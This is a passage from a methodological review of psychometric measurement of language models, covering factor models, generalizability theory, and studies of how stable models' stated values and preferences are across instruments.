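| Different values, different methods | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 | 0.05 |

The validity value of 0.25 passes the second criterion because it exceeds 0.05, but it fails the third because two different values in the same survey correlate at 0.41. Campbell and Fiske thought this failure was typical. With the same method loading, the value loading would have to exceed about 0.67 to pass the third criterion.

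Passing the criteria can also be misleading. Suppose the method factors correlate at 0.50, perhaps because models that answer "like me" in surveys also write advice that a judge scores generously on everything. The validity value rises to 0.25 + (0.36 × 0.50) = 0.43, which is higher than the correlations between different values, both within a method (0.41) and across methods (0.23). The scores therefore pass the second and third criteria, although the value still accounts for only 25% of their variance.

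### Working back from correlations to loadings

In practice, researchers know the correlations and must estimate the loadings. In confirmatory factor analysis, they decide in advance which scores load on which factors, and a program searches for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations.

For one value and three methods that share nothing else, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. In the invented matrix of 100 models, benevolence has validity values of 0.60 (survey and free text), 0.56 (survey and dilemmas) and 0.53 (free text and dilemmas). The value's share of the survey score is:

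(0.60 × 0.56) ÷ 0.53 = 0.63

The survey's reliability is 0.85, so another 22% of the variance is repeatable but unrelated to benevolence, and 15% is random error. For achievement, the same calculation gives 35% for the value, 45% for other repeatable influences and 20% for random error. The criteria showed only that achievement was a borderline case. These figures suggest that the survey score reflects other influences more than achievement.

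The formula can give impossible results on real data. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* measured responsiveness, a disposition rather than a value, through self-report, LLM judges and human raters. The correlations were 0.53 between self-report and the judges, 0.18 between self-report and the humans, and 0.59 between the judges and the humans. By the formula, responsiveness explains (0.53 × 0.59) ÷ 0.18, or 174%, of the variance in the judges' scores. Perhaps self-report and the judges share a bias that the humans don't. But with only 25 models, the study couldn't rule out that a single factor produced all three correlations and chance distorted them.

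Statisticians call a result like this an improper solution. Factor programs often produce improper solutions, usually with a negative variance for a method factor or an error term.

### Four models of the method

The main factor models differ in how they represent the method.

**Correlated traits and correlated methods.** This is the basic equation with correlations allowed among the values and among the methods, but not between a value and a method. It provides the breakdown that most researchers want, with a share for the value, the method and error. Unfortunately, it is often impossible to estimate. Eid (2000), in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*, notes that it has no unique solution if all the scores that load on a factor have equal loadings. The worked example is such a case. Its matrix has only three distinct correlations, which isn't enough to determine the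 value loading, the method loading and the two correlations between factors. Each row of this table produces exactly the same matrix:

| Value share | Method share | Correlation between values | Correlation between methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 0 | 0.12 |
| 25% | 36% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 31% | 30% | 0.35 | −0.20 |

The method has twice as much weight as the value in the first row, and the value has slightly more in the last. No amount of data could show which row is correct. If the loadings differ slightly, the solution is mathematically unique, but small sampling errors can still change the estimates greatly.

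In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, Marsh and Bailey (1991) fitted this model to 255 matrices from real data and 180 from simulated data. The model gave proper solutions for only 24% of the real matrices and 22% of the simulated ones.

Method factors may not represent method effects, even when the model fits well. Marsh (1989) reanalysed data on 189 people's attitudes to the church. The traits were their feelings, behaviour and beliefs, and the methods were four kinds of attitude scale. The model fitted very well, but seven of the 12 trait loadings weren't significant. Self-reported church attendance correlated more strongly with every method factor than with any trait factor, so the method factors had apparently absorbed a general attitude to the church. The same could happen with language models' values. If some models care more about others however a researcher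 asks, they will score higher on both benevolence and universalism under every method, and the factor model may count that difference as method variance.

The **correlated uniquenesses** model drops the method factors and instead allows the leftover parts of scores from the same method to correlate with one another. Marsh and Bailey got proper solutions for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones. In the church data, the trait factors became strong, and attendance correlated most with the behavioural factor, as the original researcher had predicted.

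This model combines method variance and random error in one leftover term, so it can't estimate the method share separately. It also assumes that different methods have unrelated biases. If the biases are related, the model counts the shared bias as part of the value. In the example with method factors that correlate at 0.50, it would put the value's share at 43% instead of 25%. This assumption is a serious weakness for language models, because the same system produces the survey answers, the advice and the choices.

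Eid's own model has one fewer method factor than there are methods, because one method serves as the reference. If the survey is the reference, the value factor for benevolence is the error-free survey score for benevolence, and the survey has no method factor. The part of the free-text score that the survey can't predict goes into a free-text factor, and the dilemmas get a factor of their own. The value and method factors are uncorrelated by definition, because each method factor contains only what is left after the prediction. With at least three values and three methods, the solution is unique even when the loadings are equal.

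The trait and method shares have a different meaning in Eid's model. In the worked example with uncorrelated methods, error-free survey and free-text scores correlate at 0.25 ÷ 0.61 = 0.41, so the survey predicts 17% of the error-free variance in free text. Eid's model therefore attributes about 10% of the observed free-text variance to what it shares with the survey and 51% to the method, whereas the basic equation gives 25% and 36%. Both breakdowns are correct, but shares from two studies can be compared only if the studies used the same model.

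The choice of reference method also affects the fit. Eid analysed ratings of 80 managers made by the managers themselves, their supervisors and their subordinates. The misfit statistic was 19.5 with self-ratings as the reference, 23.7 with supervisor ratings and 24.7 with subordinate ratings, although all three fits were acceptable. He recommends choosing the reference on theoretical grounds where possible. If a survey is the reference, any self-description the model was trained to give becomes part of the "value". Someone who wants to know what a chatbot will advise would do better to use free text as the reference and test how much of it the survey predicts.

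The model also assumes that a method distorts every value in the same way, although the size of the effect can differ. This is plausible for a general tendency to agree, but less plausible for a judge that confuses security with benevolence and scores achievement correctly.

The **direct product model**, which Michael Browne published in 1984, multiplies the value and method effects, whereas the other models add them. Apart from error, the correlation between two scores is the correlation between their values times the correlation between their methods. If benevolence and universalism correlate at 0.60 within each method, and the survey and dilemma methods correlate at 0.50, then survey benevolence and dilemma universalism should correlate at 0.30.

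In the direct product model, changing the method weakens strong relationships most and leaves a correlation of zero at zero. In the additive models, a shared method with loadings of 0.6 adds 0.36 to every correlation between values measured with it. The invented matrix looks more additive, because benevolence and achievement correlate at 0.09 within the survey but at −0.08 between the survey and the dilemmas, and multiplying by a positive number can't change the sign. A habit of answering "like me" would have this additive effect. The direct product model also lacks the basic equation's simple division into value, method and error.

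The choice of model also affects how well the value factors seem to predict other variables. Geiser, Koch and Eid's *Data-Generating Mechanisms Versus Constructively-Defined Latent Variables in Multitrait-Multimethod Analysis* responds to a 2013 study that simulated data from the first model. The first model recovered associations with outside variables accurately, while correlated uniquenesses and Eid's model gave partly biased estimates. However, researchers working with real data don't know which model generated the data.

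### Counting parameters and language models

Three values measured by three methods give nine scores, which have nine variances and 36 covariances, or 45 numbers. The first model has 33 parameters to estimate: nine value loadings, nine method loadings, nine error variances, three correlations between values and three between methods. That leaves 12 numbers to test the fit. Adding a fourth value and a fourth method gives 16 scores and 136 variances and covariances.

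| Factor model | Parameters, three by three | Parameters, four by four |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated traits and methods | 33 | 60 |
| Correlated uniquenesses | 30 | 62 |
| One method factor fewer | 28 | 53 |
| Direct product | 24 | 44 |

The larger design gives the first model 76 more variances and covariances than parameters, but the researcher has to estimate all 136 from however many language models were tested. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* tested 25, fewer than half the number of parameters. The 106 models that Zhang, Chen and colleagues surveyed would provide fewer than two per parameter, and many of those models are related. A common rule of thumb is to have at least five independent cases per parameter, or 300 language models for this design.

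Measuring all ten Schwartz values with four methods would produce 40 scores for each language model. Twenty-five models can differ in at most 24 independent ways, so some of the 40 scores would be exact combinations of others, and the standard fitting procedure wouldn't run. A model with correlated uniquenesses would need 180 correlations between leftover terms, 45 for each method, because ten values form 45 pairs.

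Human studies have had trouble fitting these models even with far more cases. Eid fitted the first model to data from 515 people on two traits, each measured by three methods, and got improper solutions. Personas could supply hundreds of cases, but the variance shares would then describe how one language model plays different characters.

### The human benchmark

*Estimating Trait, Method, and Error Variance* (Cote and Buckley, 1987), which reanalysed 70 published data sets, is the usual benchmark for people. On average, traits accounted for less than half of the variance. Later writers usually quote the averages as about 42% for the trait, 26% for the method and 32% for error.

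By this standard, the measure in the worked example is poor but not absurd. An average human measure could fail in the same way. With those shares and uncorrelated methods, it would pass the third criterion only if the correlation between traits were below about 0.37.

Researchers have good reasons not to treat 26% as a constant. Cote and Buckley used the first model, and Marsh's criticism applies to it whenever the traits are substantially correlated. Some of the 26% may therefore be trait variance, as in the church data. Later critics also argued that the amount of variance a method adds depends on the construct as well as the method. A researcher can't use an average over 70 data sets to determine how much a six-point scale distorts ratings of benevolence, whether the respondent is a person or a chatbot.

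### What researchers have fitted to language model data

No study published by October 2026 appears to have fitted any of these four models to language models' value scores. Serapio-García and colleagues had a multitrait-multimethod matrix for personality but judged it by average differences between correlations. There is therefore no estimate of how much of a language model's benevolence score comes from benevolence rather than from method or error.

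The closest work concerns personality and attitudes to risk. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 language models with a model that has a trait, a response bias and noise. They separated the first two by comparing forward items, such as "I worry about things", with reversed ones, such as "I keep my cool". A neurotic respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent with a bias towards high numbers agrees with both. Across respondents, the average answers to the two kinds of item should therefore correlate negatively if traits dominate and positively if bias does. If that correlation is ρ, then:

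share of bias = (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the language models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variance in people and 84% in the models. Across all five personality traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variance in people and 81–90% in the models.

The 81–90% should not be compared directly with Cote and Buckley's 26%. Meyer and colleagues left noise out of the total, and if Cote and Buckley had done the same, their method share would be nearly 40%. That share also includes everything a method adds, whereas Meyer and colleagues measured only a uniform push towards one end of the scale. The fair comparison is with Meyer and colleagues' own human sample, and the gap there is still very large.

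The result depends on which language models are in the sample. Each share is a proportion of the variation between respondents, so if assistants have nearly identical personalities, even a modest bias will account for most of that variation. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models were less biased on average, though still more biased than the average person.

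Schwartz's 21 portraits include no reversed items, so researchers would have to write some before they could run the same analysis on values. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier option, reversing the response scale for half the items, but they haven't tested it.

Other studies extract factors from questionnaires alone, so they can't separate the value from the method. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, wellbeing and other topics. One component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. Its links to individual items suggest that it partly reflects how readily a model claims inner experiences and partly how far it gives socially desirable answers. This seems like a response tendency, but the correlations alone can't confirm that because,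 as Marsh points out, a single general factor is mathematically the same whether the researcher calls it a trait or a method.

Some standard statistics do not separate variance due to the value from variance due to the method. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) assesses convergent validity in several language models by checking that items load at 0.50 or more on their construct and that the construct captures at least half of the items' variance. If all the benevolence items in a survey had the loadings from the worked example, they would share 61% of their variance and pass both checks, although only 25% of their variance would come from benevolence.

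A strict factor model can fit poorly even without a method factor. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* fitted a model in which each questionnaire item measured a single disposition. The model's comparative fit index was 0.53, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Because so few independent language models are available, estimating a few average shares of variance, for instance as variance components, is more realistic than estimating a separate pair of loadings for every score.

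## Generalizability theory and how much of a score belongs to the instrument

Generalizability theory divides the variance in a set of scores among its sources, such as differences between models, instruments and repetitions. Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced the theory in 1963 and published a full account in 1972. The theory estimates only one variance for each source across the whole dataset.

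Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, quote Cronbach's reasoning that any test score is one of many that would have served the same purpose, because the tester could have chosen other questions or another day. Ideally we would have the person's average over all acceptable observations, which Cronbach called the universe score. A language model's universe score for benevolence is its average over every instrument the researcher would accept as a measure of benevolence. Someone who uses a single survey treats the result as if it were that average, and generalizability theory provides a way to estimate how good a substitute it is.

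Facets are the conditions that vary between observations, such as instruments and repetitions. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, stresses that each investigator decides which conditions are acceptable. Two researchers can therefore get different answers from the same data without either making a mistake.

### The sources of variance

If a researcher measures several values in several models, uses several instruments and repeats every measurement, the variance has eight sources:

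| Source | What it means |
|---|---|
| Model | A model scores higher than others on every value, whatever the instrument |
| Value | All models score higher on benevolence than on power |
| Instrument | One instrument gives higher scores than another |
| Model × value | A model's own profile, meaning how its priorities differ from other models' under every instrument |
| Model × instrument | A model agrees with everything in surveys but not in dilemmas |
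| Value × instrument | The survey makes benevolence look more important, for all models |
| Model × value × instrument | A model's profile changes with the instrument |
| Repetition | The score changes when the researcher runs the same measurement again |

The "model × value" term is the part of a score that reflects the model and holds across instruments. The "model × value × instrument" term depends on which instrument is used, so researchers who use only one instrument can mistake it for a fact about the model.

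The average correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix give rough estimates of the five sources that involve the model or the repetition. In the invented matrix of 100 models, different values measured by different methods correlated at 0.03 on average. These scores share only the model's general tendency to score high or low, so the model component is 0.03. Scores for the same value from different methods also share the model's profile, and they correlated at 0.35 on average, which leaves 0.32 for the profile. Different values measured by the same method correlated at 0.19, so the model × instrument component is about 0.17. The average reliability was 0.72, and subtracting these three components leaves 0.20 for the part of the profile that changes with the instrument. The remaining 0.28 is random error. On average, then, Campbell and Fiske's third criterion is met when the profile component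 (0.32) is larger than the model × instrument component (0.17).

### The generalizability coefficient

The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in observed scores that a fresh sample of instruments and repetitions would reproduce. For a model's profile, the formula is:

coefficient = σ²<sub>MV</sub> ÷ (σ²<sub>MV</sub> + σ²<sub>MVI</sub> ÷ *n*<sub>I</sub> + σ²<sub>R</sub> ÷ (*n*<sub>I</sub> × *n*<sub>R</sub>))

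Here σ²<sub>MV</sub> is the variance of the profile, σ²<sub>MVI</sub> is the variance of the part that changes with the instrument, and σ²<sub>R</sub> is the variance between repetitions. The researcher averages over *n*<sub>I</sub> instruments and runs each one *n*<sub>R</sub> times. With the invented figures and one run of each of the three methods, the coefficient is 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.20/3 + 0.28/3), or 0.67.

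The other sources of variance are left out because they don't affect this comparison. A habit of answering "like me" raises all of a model's value scores together, so their order stays the same. If an instrument raises benevolence scores, it does so for every model and doesn't change the differences between them.

The coefficient also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. In Brennan's example, students write on three essay topics and two raters mark each essay. The coefficient is 0.74 if the researcher wants to generalise to other topics, but 0.88 if the claim covers only those three. The second figure is higher because differences in how well a student handles each topic no longer count as error, but the researcher can't use it to infer how the students would do on a fourth topic.

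### Hung's study of model preferences

Earlier studies of what models prefer disagreed, including about whether those preferences are coherent. The studies used different models, outcomes and instruments, so nobody could tell what caused the disagreement. In August 2026, Hung kept the models and outcomes the same and varied the instrument.

The study covered 15 outcomes that might affect a model's welfare. They included shutdown, deletion of its weights (the numbers that training produces), human oversight, repetitive work, and memory across conversations. These are preferences over outcomes, not Schwartz values, so "outcome" replaces "value" in the formulas. Each of eight models faced every outcome five times through each of five instruments:

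- a forced choice between two described states of the world
- a prediction of the choice the model was about to make
- a ramp that stated a cost in numbers
- a ramp that stated a cost in words
- a direct question about the rate at which one outcome trades against another

The first two produced utilities, the ramps produced switch points, and the last produced log exchange rates. The design required 3,000 scores, based on 11,400 answers.

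The analysis needed a complete set of scores, which left five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are the variance components:

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model × outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument × outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Repetition | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

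The components for model, instrument and model × instrument are missing because Hung's standardisation within each model and instrument sets them to zero. The study therefore can't show whether one model is generally more willing than another to accept outcomes.

The main result compares the two terms that describe how models' preferences differ:

0.1963 ÷ (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

Of the repeatable variance that distinguishes one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% changes with the instrument. This repeatable variance makes up only 21% of the total variance.

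Estimation error alone would produce some apparent dependence on the instrument. To find out how much, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had a single set of preferences and all five instruments measured it. The average share was 0.278, the 95th percentile was 0.365 and the highest was 0.442. The real figure is about twice the highest simulated one, so differences in the instruments' precision can't explain it. But the simulation doesn't rule out a badly written instrument, which would also raise the share.

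### Why more instruments help more than more repetitions

For five instruments and five repetitions, the published components give a coefficient of:

0.0279 ÷ (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.0279 ÷ 0.08028 = 0.348

For one instrument and one repetition, it is 0.0279 ÷ 0.5521, or 0.051.

Extra repetitions shrink only the last term in the formula, while extra instruments shrink the last two. The difference is large even when the total number of scores stays the same:

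| Instruments | Repetitions of each | Scores per outcome | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.57 |

Doubling the repetitions in Hung's design from five to ten would raise the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the number of instruments instead would raise it to 0.516. With five instruments, no number of repetitions could raise the coefficient above 0.415.

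Rearranging the formula gives the number of instruments needed for a target coefficient *G*:

*n*<sub>I</sub> = *G* ÷ (1 − *G*) × (σ²<sub>MVI</sub> + σ²<sub>R</sub> ÷ *n*<sub>R</sub>) ÷ σ²<sub>MV</sub>

A common standard for decisions about individual cases is a coefficient of 0.80. With five repetitions of each instrument, a researcher would need 4 × (0.1963 + 0.0656) ÷ 0.0279 = 37.5, rounded up to 38 instruments, to reach it. A coefficient of 0.70 would take 22, and 0.50 would take 10. Repetition still helps somewhat, because a researcher who ran each instrument only once would need 76 to reach 0.80, and writing a new instrument usually takes far more work than rerunning an old one.

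These projections assume that the new instruments would differ from one another about as much as the first five do. Thirty-three rewordings of the forced choice would give similar results, but would bring the average no closer to what a ramp or an exchange rate measures. Shavelson and Webb discuss an old objection that researchers choose test items deliberately, so they have no random sample to generalise from. One reply is that the items only need to be exchangeable with others the researcher could have used. Exchangeability is harder to defend for Hung's instruments, because two of the five are ramps and two others concern the same forced choice.

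*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also found, in a study of safety ratings, that varying the instrument helped more than repetition. Differences between LLM judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and repetition for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts without repetition would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one prompt. Running five prompts eight times each would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. But extra judges can't remove an error they all make. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 models rated school lessons. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error, and much of the rest was common to the models.

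### Why a single instrument looks reliable

A researcher who used only one of Hung's instruments would probably not notice a problem. With five repetitions, the coefficient for using the same instrument again is (0.0279 + 0.1963) ÷ (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279/5), or 0.77, but the coefficient for using a different instrument is 0.10. The published components thus predict the fairly stable profiles that many single-instrument studies report when they repeat the test. With all five instruments together, the coefficient for repeating the same five is 0.84.

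Hung concludes that a study with one instrument and one repetition reproduces about a twentieth of the variance in the profile it reports. This is true of how a model's preferences *differ* from other models'. A user may only want to know whether a model would rather avoid shutdown or repetitive work, and preferences that all models share are then part of the answer. Adding the outcome component (0.1883) to the model's share, and the instrument × outcome component (0.3124) to the error, gives the coefficient for the full ranking:

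(0.1883 + 0.0279) ÷ (0.2162 + 0.5087/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.65

For one instrument and one repetition, the coefficient is 0.21, about four times as high as 0.051. Reaching 0.80 would take 11 instruments instead of 38, but 11 is still more than anyone has used. The shared ranking might also come from a bias common to all five instruments, which this calculation would count as preference.

### Agreement within and across families of instruments

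Hung also averaged the scores over the eight models and correlated the instruments across the 15 outcomes. The forced choice and the prediction of that choice correlated at 0.99, which makes them almost the same instrument. The two ramps correlated at 0.86, but the forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and at −0.29 with the verbal ramp.

Hung interprets the last two figures as showing orderings "with no relationship to each other". That is too strong for 15 outcomes, because the 95% interval around 0.01 runs from about −0.50 to 0.52. The orderings could still agree moderately, but not nearly as closely as those within each family.

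Averaging over models removes most of what is distinctive about each one. These correlations therefore mainly reflect the instrument × outcome component, and they don't explain the 87.6%. The instruments give different results both for what models generally prefer and for how one model differs from another.

The negative correlation could be an error. All the scores ran in the same direction, so Hung had predicted only positive correlations between instruments, but two of the ten were negative, both involving the verbal ramp. The ramp's published source covered only unfavourable outcomes, so Hung had to write the favourable wording, which may run in the wrong direction. If the whole ramp were backwards, correcting it would change its correlation with the numerical ramp from 0.86 to −0.86, which would be strange for two such similar tasks. An error that affected only the favourable outcomes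 is more plausible.

### Which preferences survived a change of instrument

The 87.6% is an average over outcomes with very different results. This table gives separate analyses of each outcome, with coefficients for five instruments and five repetitions.

| Outcome | Variance between models | Variance that changes with the instrument | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.894 |
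| Criticism | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.769 |
| Properties of a successor model | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.746 |
| Engaging work | 0.042 | 0.068 | 0.624 |
| Seven other outcomes | 0.003–0.038 | 0.029–0.226 | 0.092–0.460 |
| Memory across conversations | 0 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Reduction in computing power | 0 | 0.267 | 0 |
| Leaving a distressing interaction | 0 | 0.326 | 0 |
| Deletion of weights | 0 | 0.683 | 0 |

Human oversight is the only outcome with a coefficient above 0.80. The instruments largely agreed on which models were more willing to accept oversight, but a high coefficient doesn't mean that the models wanted it. Human oversight and the properties of a successor together account for about 60% of the variance between models summed over all 15 outcomes, so the overall coefficient would probably be much lower without them.

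These estimates are also imprecise, because each is based on only five models. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.99 for human oversight, so its coefficient is clearly above zero but may be below 0.80. The lower bound is about 0.14 for criticism and about 0.05 for a successor's properties.

The zeros were negative estimates that Hung replaced with zero, as Cronbach and his colleagues suggested. The method estimates the variance between models by subtraction, so the result is negative if models differ less across instruments than expected from noise. A zero doesn't mean that models are indifferent, because deletion of weights had the largest instrument-dependent variance of any outcome. The models did differ, but how they differed depended on the instrument.

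These instruments couldn't reliably distinguish one model's preferences from another's on retirement or on ending conversations. This matters in practice because Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and to asking models about their retirement beforehand, and some Claude models can already end a distressing conversation.

### Refusals and excluded models

The direct question about exchange rates got usable answers 71.9% of the time and refusals 8.6% of the time, whereas the verbal ramp got usable answers 92.3% of the time. The five models in the main analysis gave usable answers to at least 98.5% of the questions, but the other three did worse:

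| Excluded model | Usable | Refused | Malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1% | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3% | 18.4% | 14.7% |
| Hermes 3 | 37.1% | 1.3% | 54.3% |

The length limit cut off 32.4% of Hermes's replies. Claude's usable exchange rates were all exactly zero, so it had no profile on that instrument to compare with the others.

Gemini stayed in the analysis even though 96% of its exchange rates were also zero. Standardising gives its scores the same spread as a full set of preferences, so a few odd replies could look like a strong profile. The resulting disagreement with the other instruments would count as instrument dependence.

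The exclusions also weaken a comparison between Hermes and Llama, which have the same base weights but different later training. Their average preferences correlated at only 0.05, which Hung tentatively takes as a sign that preferences come from the later training. But Hermes gave so few usable answers that its scores barely correlated with any other model's, so noise is an equally good explanation.

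### What the robustness checks answer

Hung recalculated the 87.6% in 13 ways:

| Change to the analysis | Share that depends on the instrument |
|---|---|
| Drop one instrument at a time | 0.813–0.934 |
| Drop one model at a time | 0.784–0.925 |
| Drop four outcomes whose verbal ramp didn't vary intensity | 0.777 |
| Recover answers from cut-off replies | 0.879 |
| Estimate switch points with a logistic curve | 0.909 |

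Dropping one instrument at a time shows that the result doesn't depend on the verbal ramp, since the share stays above 0.81 without it. The same check addresses the concern about Gemini's exchange rates and shows that the result doesn't depend on including both the forced choice and its near-duplicate. If those two agree about individual models as well as on average, including both makes the share too low, because their agreement is attributed to the model.

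Dropping one model at a time shows that the result doesn't depend on any single one of the five. This check can't show whether the result would hold for Claude, Llama and Hermes, because the analysis doesn't include them. Their scores may well depend even more on the instrument, given how much their refusals and malformed answers varied, but the study doesn't establish that.

All these checks reuse the same responses, so they also don't measure sampling error. Shavelson and Webb call unstable variance estimates the "Achilles heel" of the theory. They cite simulations in which stable estimates of the facets' own variances needed at least eight conditions of each facet. Hung had five instruments. The usual 95% interval around the coefficient of 0.348, reconstructed from the published components, runs from about 0.04 to 0.58. The number of instruments needed to reach 0.80 could therefore be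 anywhere from 15 to several hundred. It's reasonable to conclude that five instruments were not enough, but the estimate of 38 is too uncertain to plan a study around.

The 87.6% share also depends on how similar the models are. Averaged over the instruments, the preferences of the five remaining models correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.95. Such similarity raises the share, as it does the bias shares that Meyer and colleagues reported for personality, so a set of models with more varied training could give a much lower figure.

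Each instrument had only one wording, and all the questions were in one language and went through one online service. The study therefore can't separate the effect of using a ramp from the effect of that ramp's particular phrasing. Hung had also planned to vary the wording and the deployment context, but ran the study in a short research sprint and didn't get to either. Hung, the sole author, recorded the predictions and analysis rules in the project's own repository, not with an independent registry. The repository also holds every raw response, so other researchers can check the calculations.

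The sprint also left out a planned behavioural task, in which models would have made choices with real penalties or rewards inside the task. This may be the most important gap, because all five instruments relied on verbal questions about preferences. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they preferred with what they chose while moving through a virtual environment, and generally found robust correlations. If results from a behavioural task agreed with those from the forced choice but not with those from the ramps, the low coefficient would be better evidence about the ramps than about how stable models' preferences are.

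## How well questionnaires agree with generated text

Hung's five instruments all asked models about their preferences. A harder test is to compare a model's questionnaire answers with text it writes for another purpose, such as advising a user. Two studies came closer to this in 2024. Ren and colleagues turned questionnaire statements into requests for advice. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models' political answers changed when they could reply in their own words instead of picking an option. Four later studies compare questionnaires with text more systematically, but only two cover Schwartz's values.

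### Questionnaires and the probabilities of ready-made answers

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares eight open models' scores on value questionnaires with the probabilities the models assign to prewritten answers in Value Portrait, which human ratings have linked to values. For each model, the researchers ranked the ten values by questionnaire score and by the score based on these probabilities, then correlated the two rankings. They also compared the 40-item and 21-item versions of the PVQ to see how well two questionnaires agree.

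The text scores in the third column add up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, and those in the last column average them.

| Model | PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | PVQ-40 and text (sum) | PVQ-40 and text (per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 | 0.10 | −0.36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.81 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.45 | −0.27 |
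| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.85 | −0.08 | −0.58 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.31 | −0.04 |

The two questionnaires agreed with each other at 0.74 on average, but the longer one agreed with the text scores at only 0.31 and the shorter one at 0.28. Results were similar for personality, where two Big Five inventories agreed with each other at 0.77 but with the text scores at 0.26 and 0.11.

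The researchers describe the gap as robust because it is significant under both scoring rules, but the level of agreement depends on the rule. Per-token scoring lowered it in all eight models and brought the average down to about zero. The summed score favours values with short answers, which may have helped benevolence. Benevolence ranked first in the summed text scores of seven models and second in the eighth, and it was also among the top three values in every model's PVQ-40 profile. Some of the 0.31 may therefore come from answer length.

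A ranking of values that all the models share could also have produced the agreement. Centring each model's published scores and then subtracting each value's average across the eight models removes any such shared ranking. The remaining differences in PVQ-40 and summed text scores correlate at 0.28, so the questionnaire seems to contain a little information about how a particular model's text differs from other models' text. But the 95% interval would run from 0.04 to 0.49 even if all the scores were independent, and the eight models come from only three developers.

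People tended to identify with the ready-made answers that matched their own value profiles. The effect was statistically clear but tiny, with a partial correlation of 0.06 in 24,320 ratings from 559 participants. A low correlation is unsurprising because a single rating is very noisy. But it doesn't show how closely a model's two profiles should agree, and the researchers warn against comparing the sizes of the human and model effects. The participants were also rating text on a screen, whereas the models' scores come from the probability of producing that text.

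### Recognisable items and desirable answers

One explanation for the gap is that questionnaire items reveal what they measure. If a model detects that several portraits concern benevolence, it can give them similar answers without giving benevolence a general priority that would also affect its advice.

The researchers first looked at how consistently models answered items about the same value. In the PVQ-40, the value that an item measures explained 53% of the variation in item scores, compared with 23% expected by chance. For the text scores, it explained about 4%, the same as expected by chance. The ready-made answers don't fully explain this result, because the figure for human ratings of the same answers was above chance (8.4%, compared with 2.3%).

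They then asked the models whether each item measured a given value. Recognition averaged 0.69 for the PVQ-40, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, and 0.09 for Value Portrait, which covered both values and personality traits. But many of the links between the ready-made answers and values are probably due to chance. A model can't recognise a value that an answer doesn't express, so the low score may partly reflect bad labels rather than subtle items.

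Rewriting the questionnaire is a better test. The researchers replaced all 40 portraits with concrete descriptions that name the value less directly. The original conformity portrait described someone who follows rules even when nobody is watching, and its replacement describes someone who waits at a red light at an empty junction at 3 a.m. A rewritten benevolence portrait describes the person friends phone first when they are moving house.

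| Measure | Original PVQ-40 | Rewritten PVQ-40 |
|---|---|---|
| Models' recognition of the value | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Variation explained by the value | 53% | 43% |
| Agreement with text scores | 0.31 | 0.42 |

Questionnaire answers agreed more closely with the generated text, but were still far from matching it. The drop in consistency was significant for personality, where the share of variation explained fell from 49% to 24%, but not for values (*p* = 0.078). We can conclude little from the PVQ result, because the models still recognised the rewritten portraits nearly as well as the originals.

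The rewriting also doesn't stop models from favouring socially desirable answers. Helping a friend move house is recognisably good even without Schwartz's term "benevolence". To test for desirability, researchers would have to write portraits in which the caring person also looks foolish or unfair, or have models choose between equally attractive descriptions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, which covers dispositions rather than values, cites a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues in which models' Big Five answers moved towards the desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they received more items. Presenting one item at a time, as in the PVQ study, should reduce that effect, but a model can still identify the answer that sounds better.

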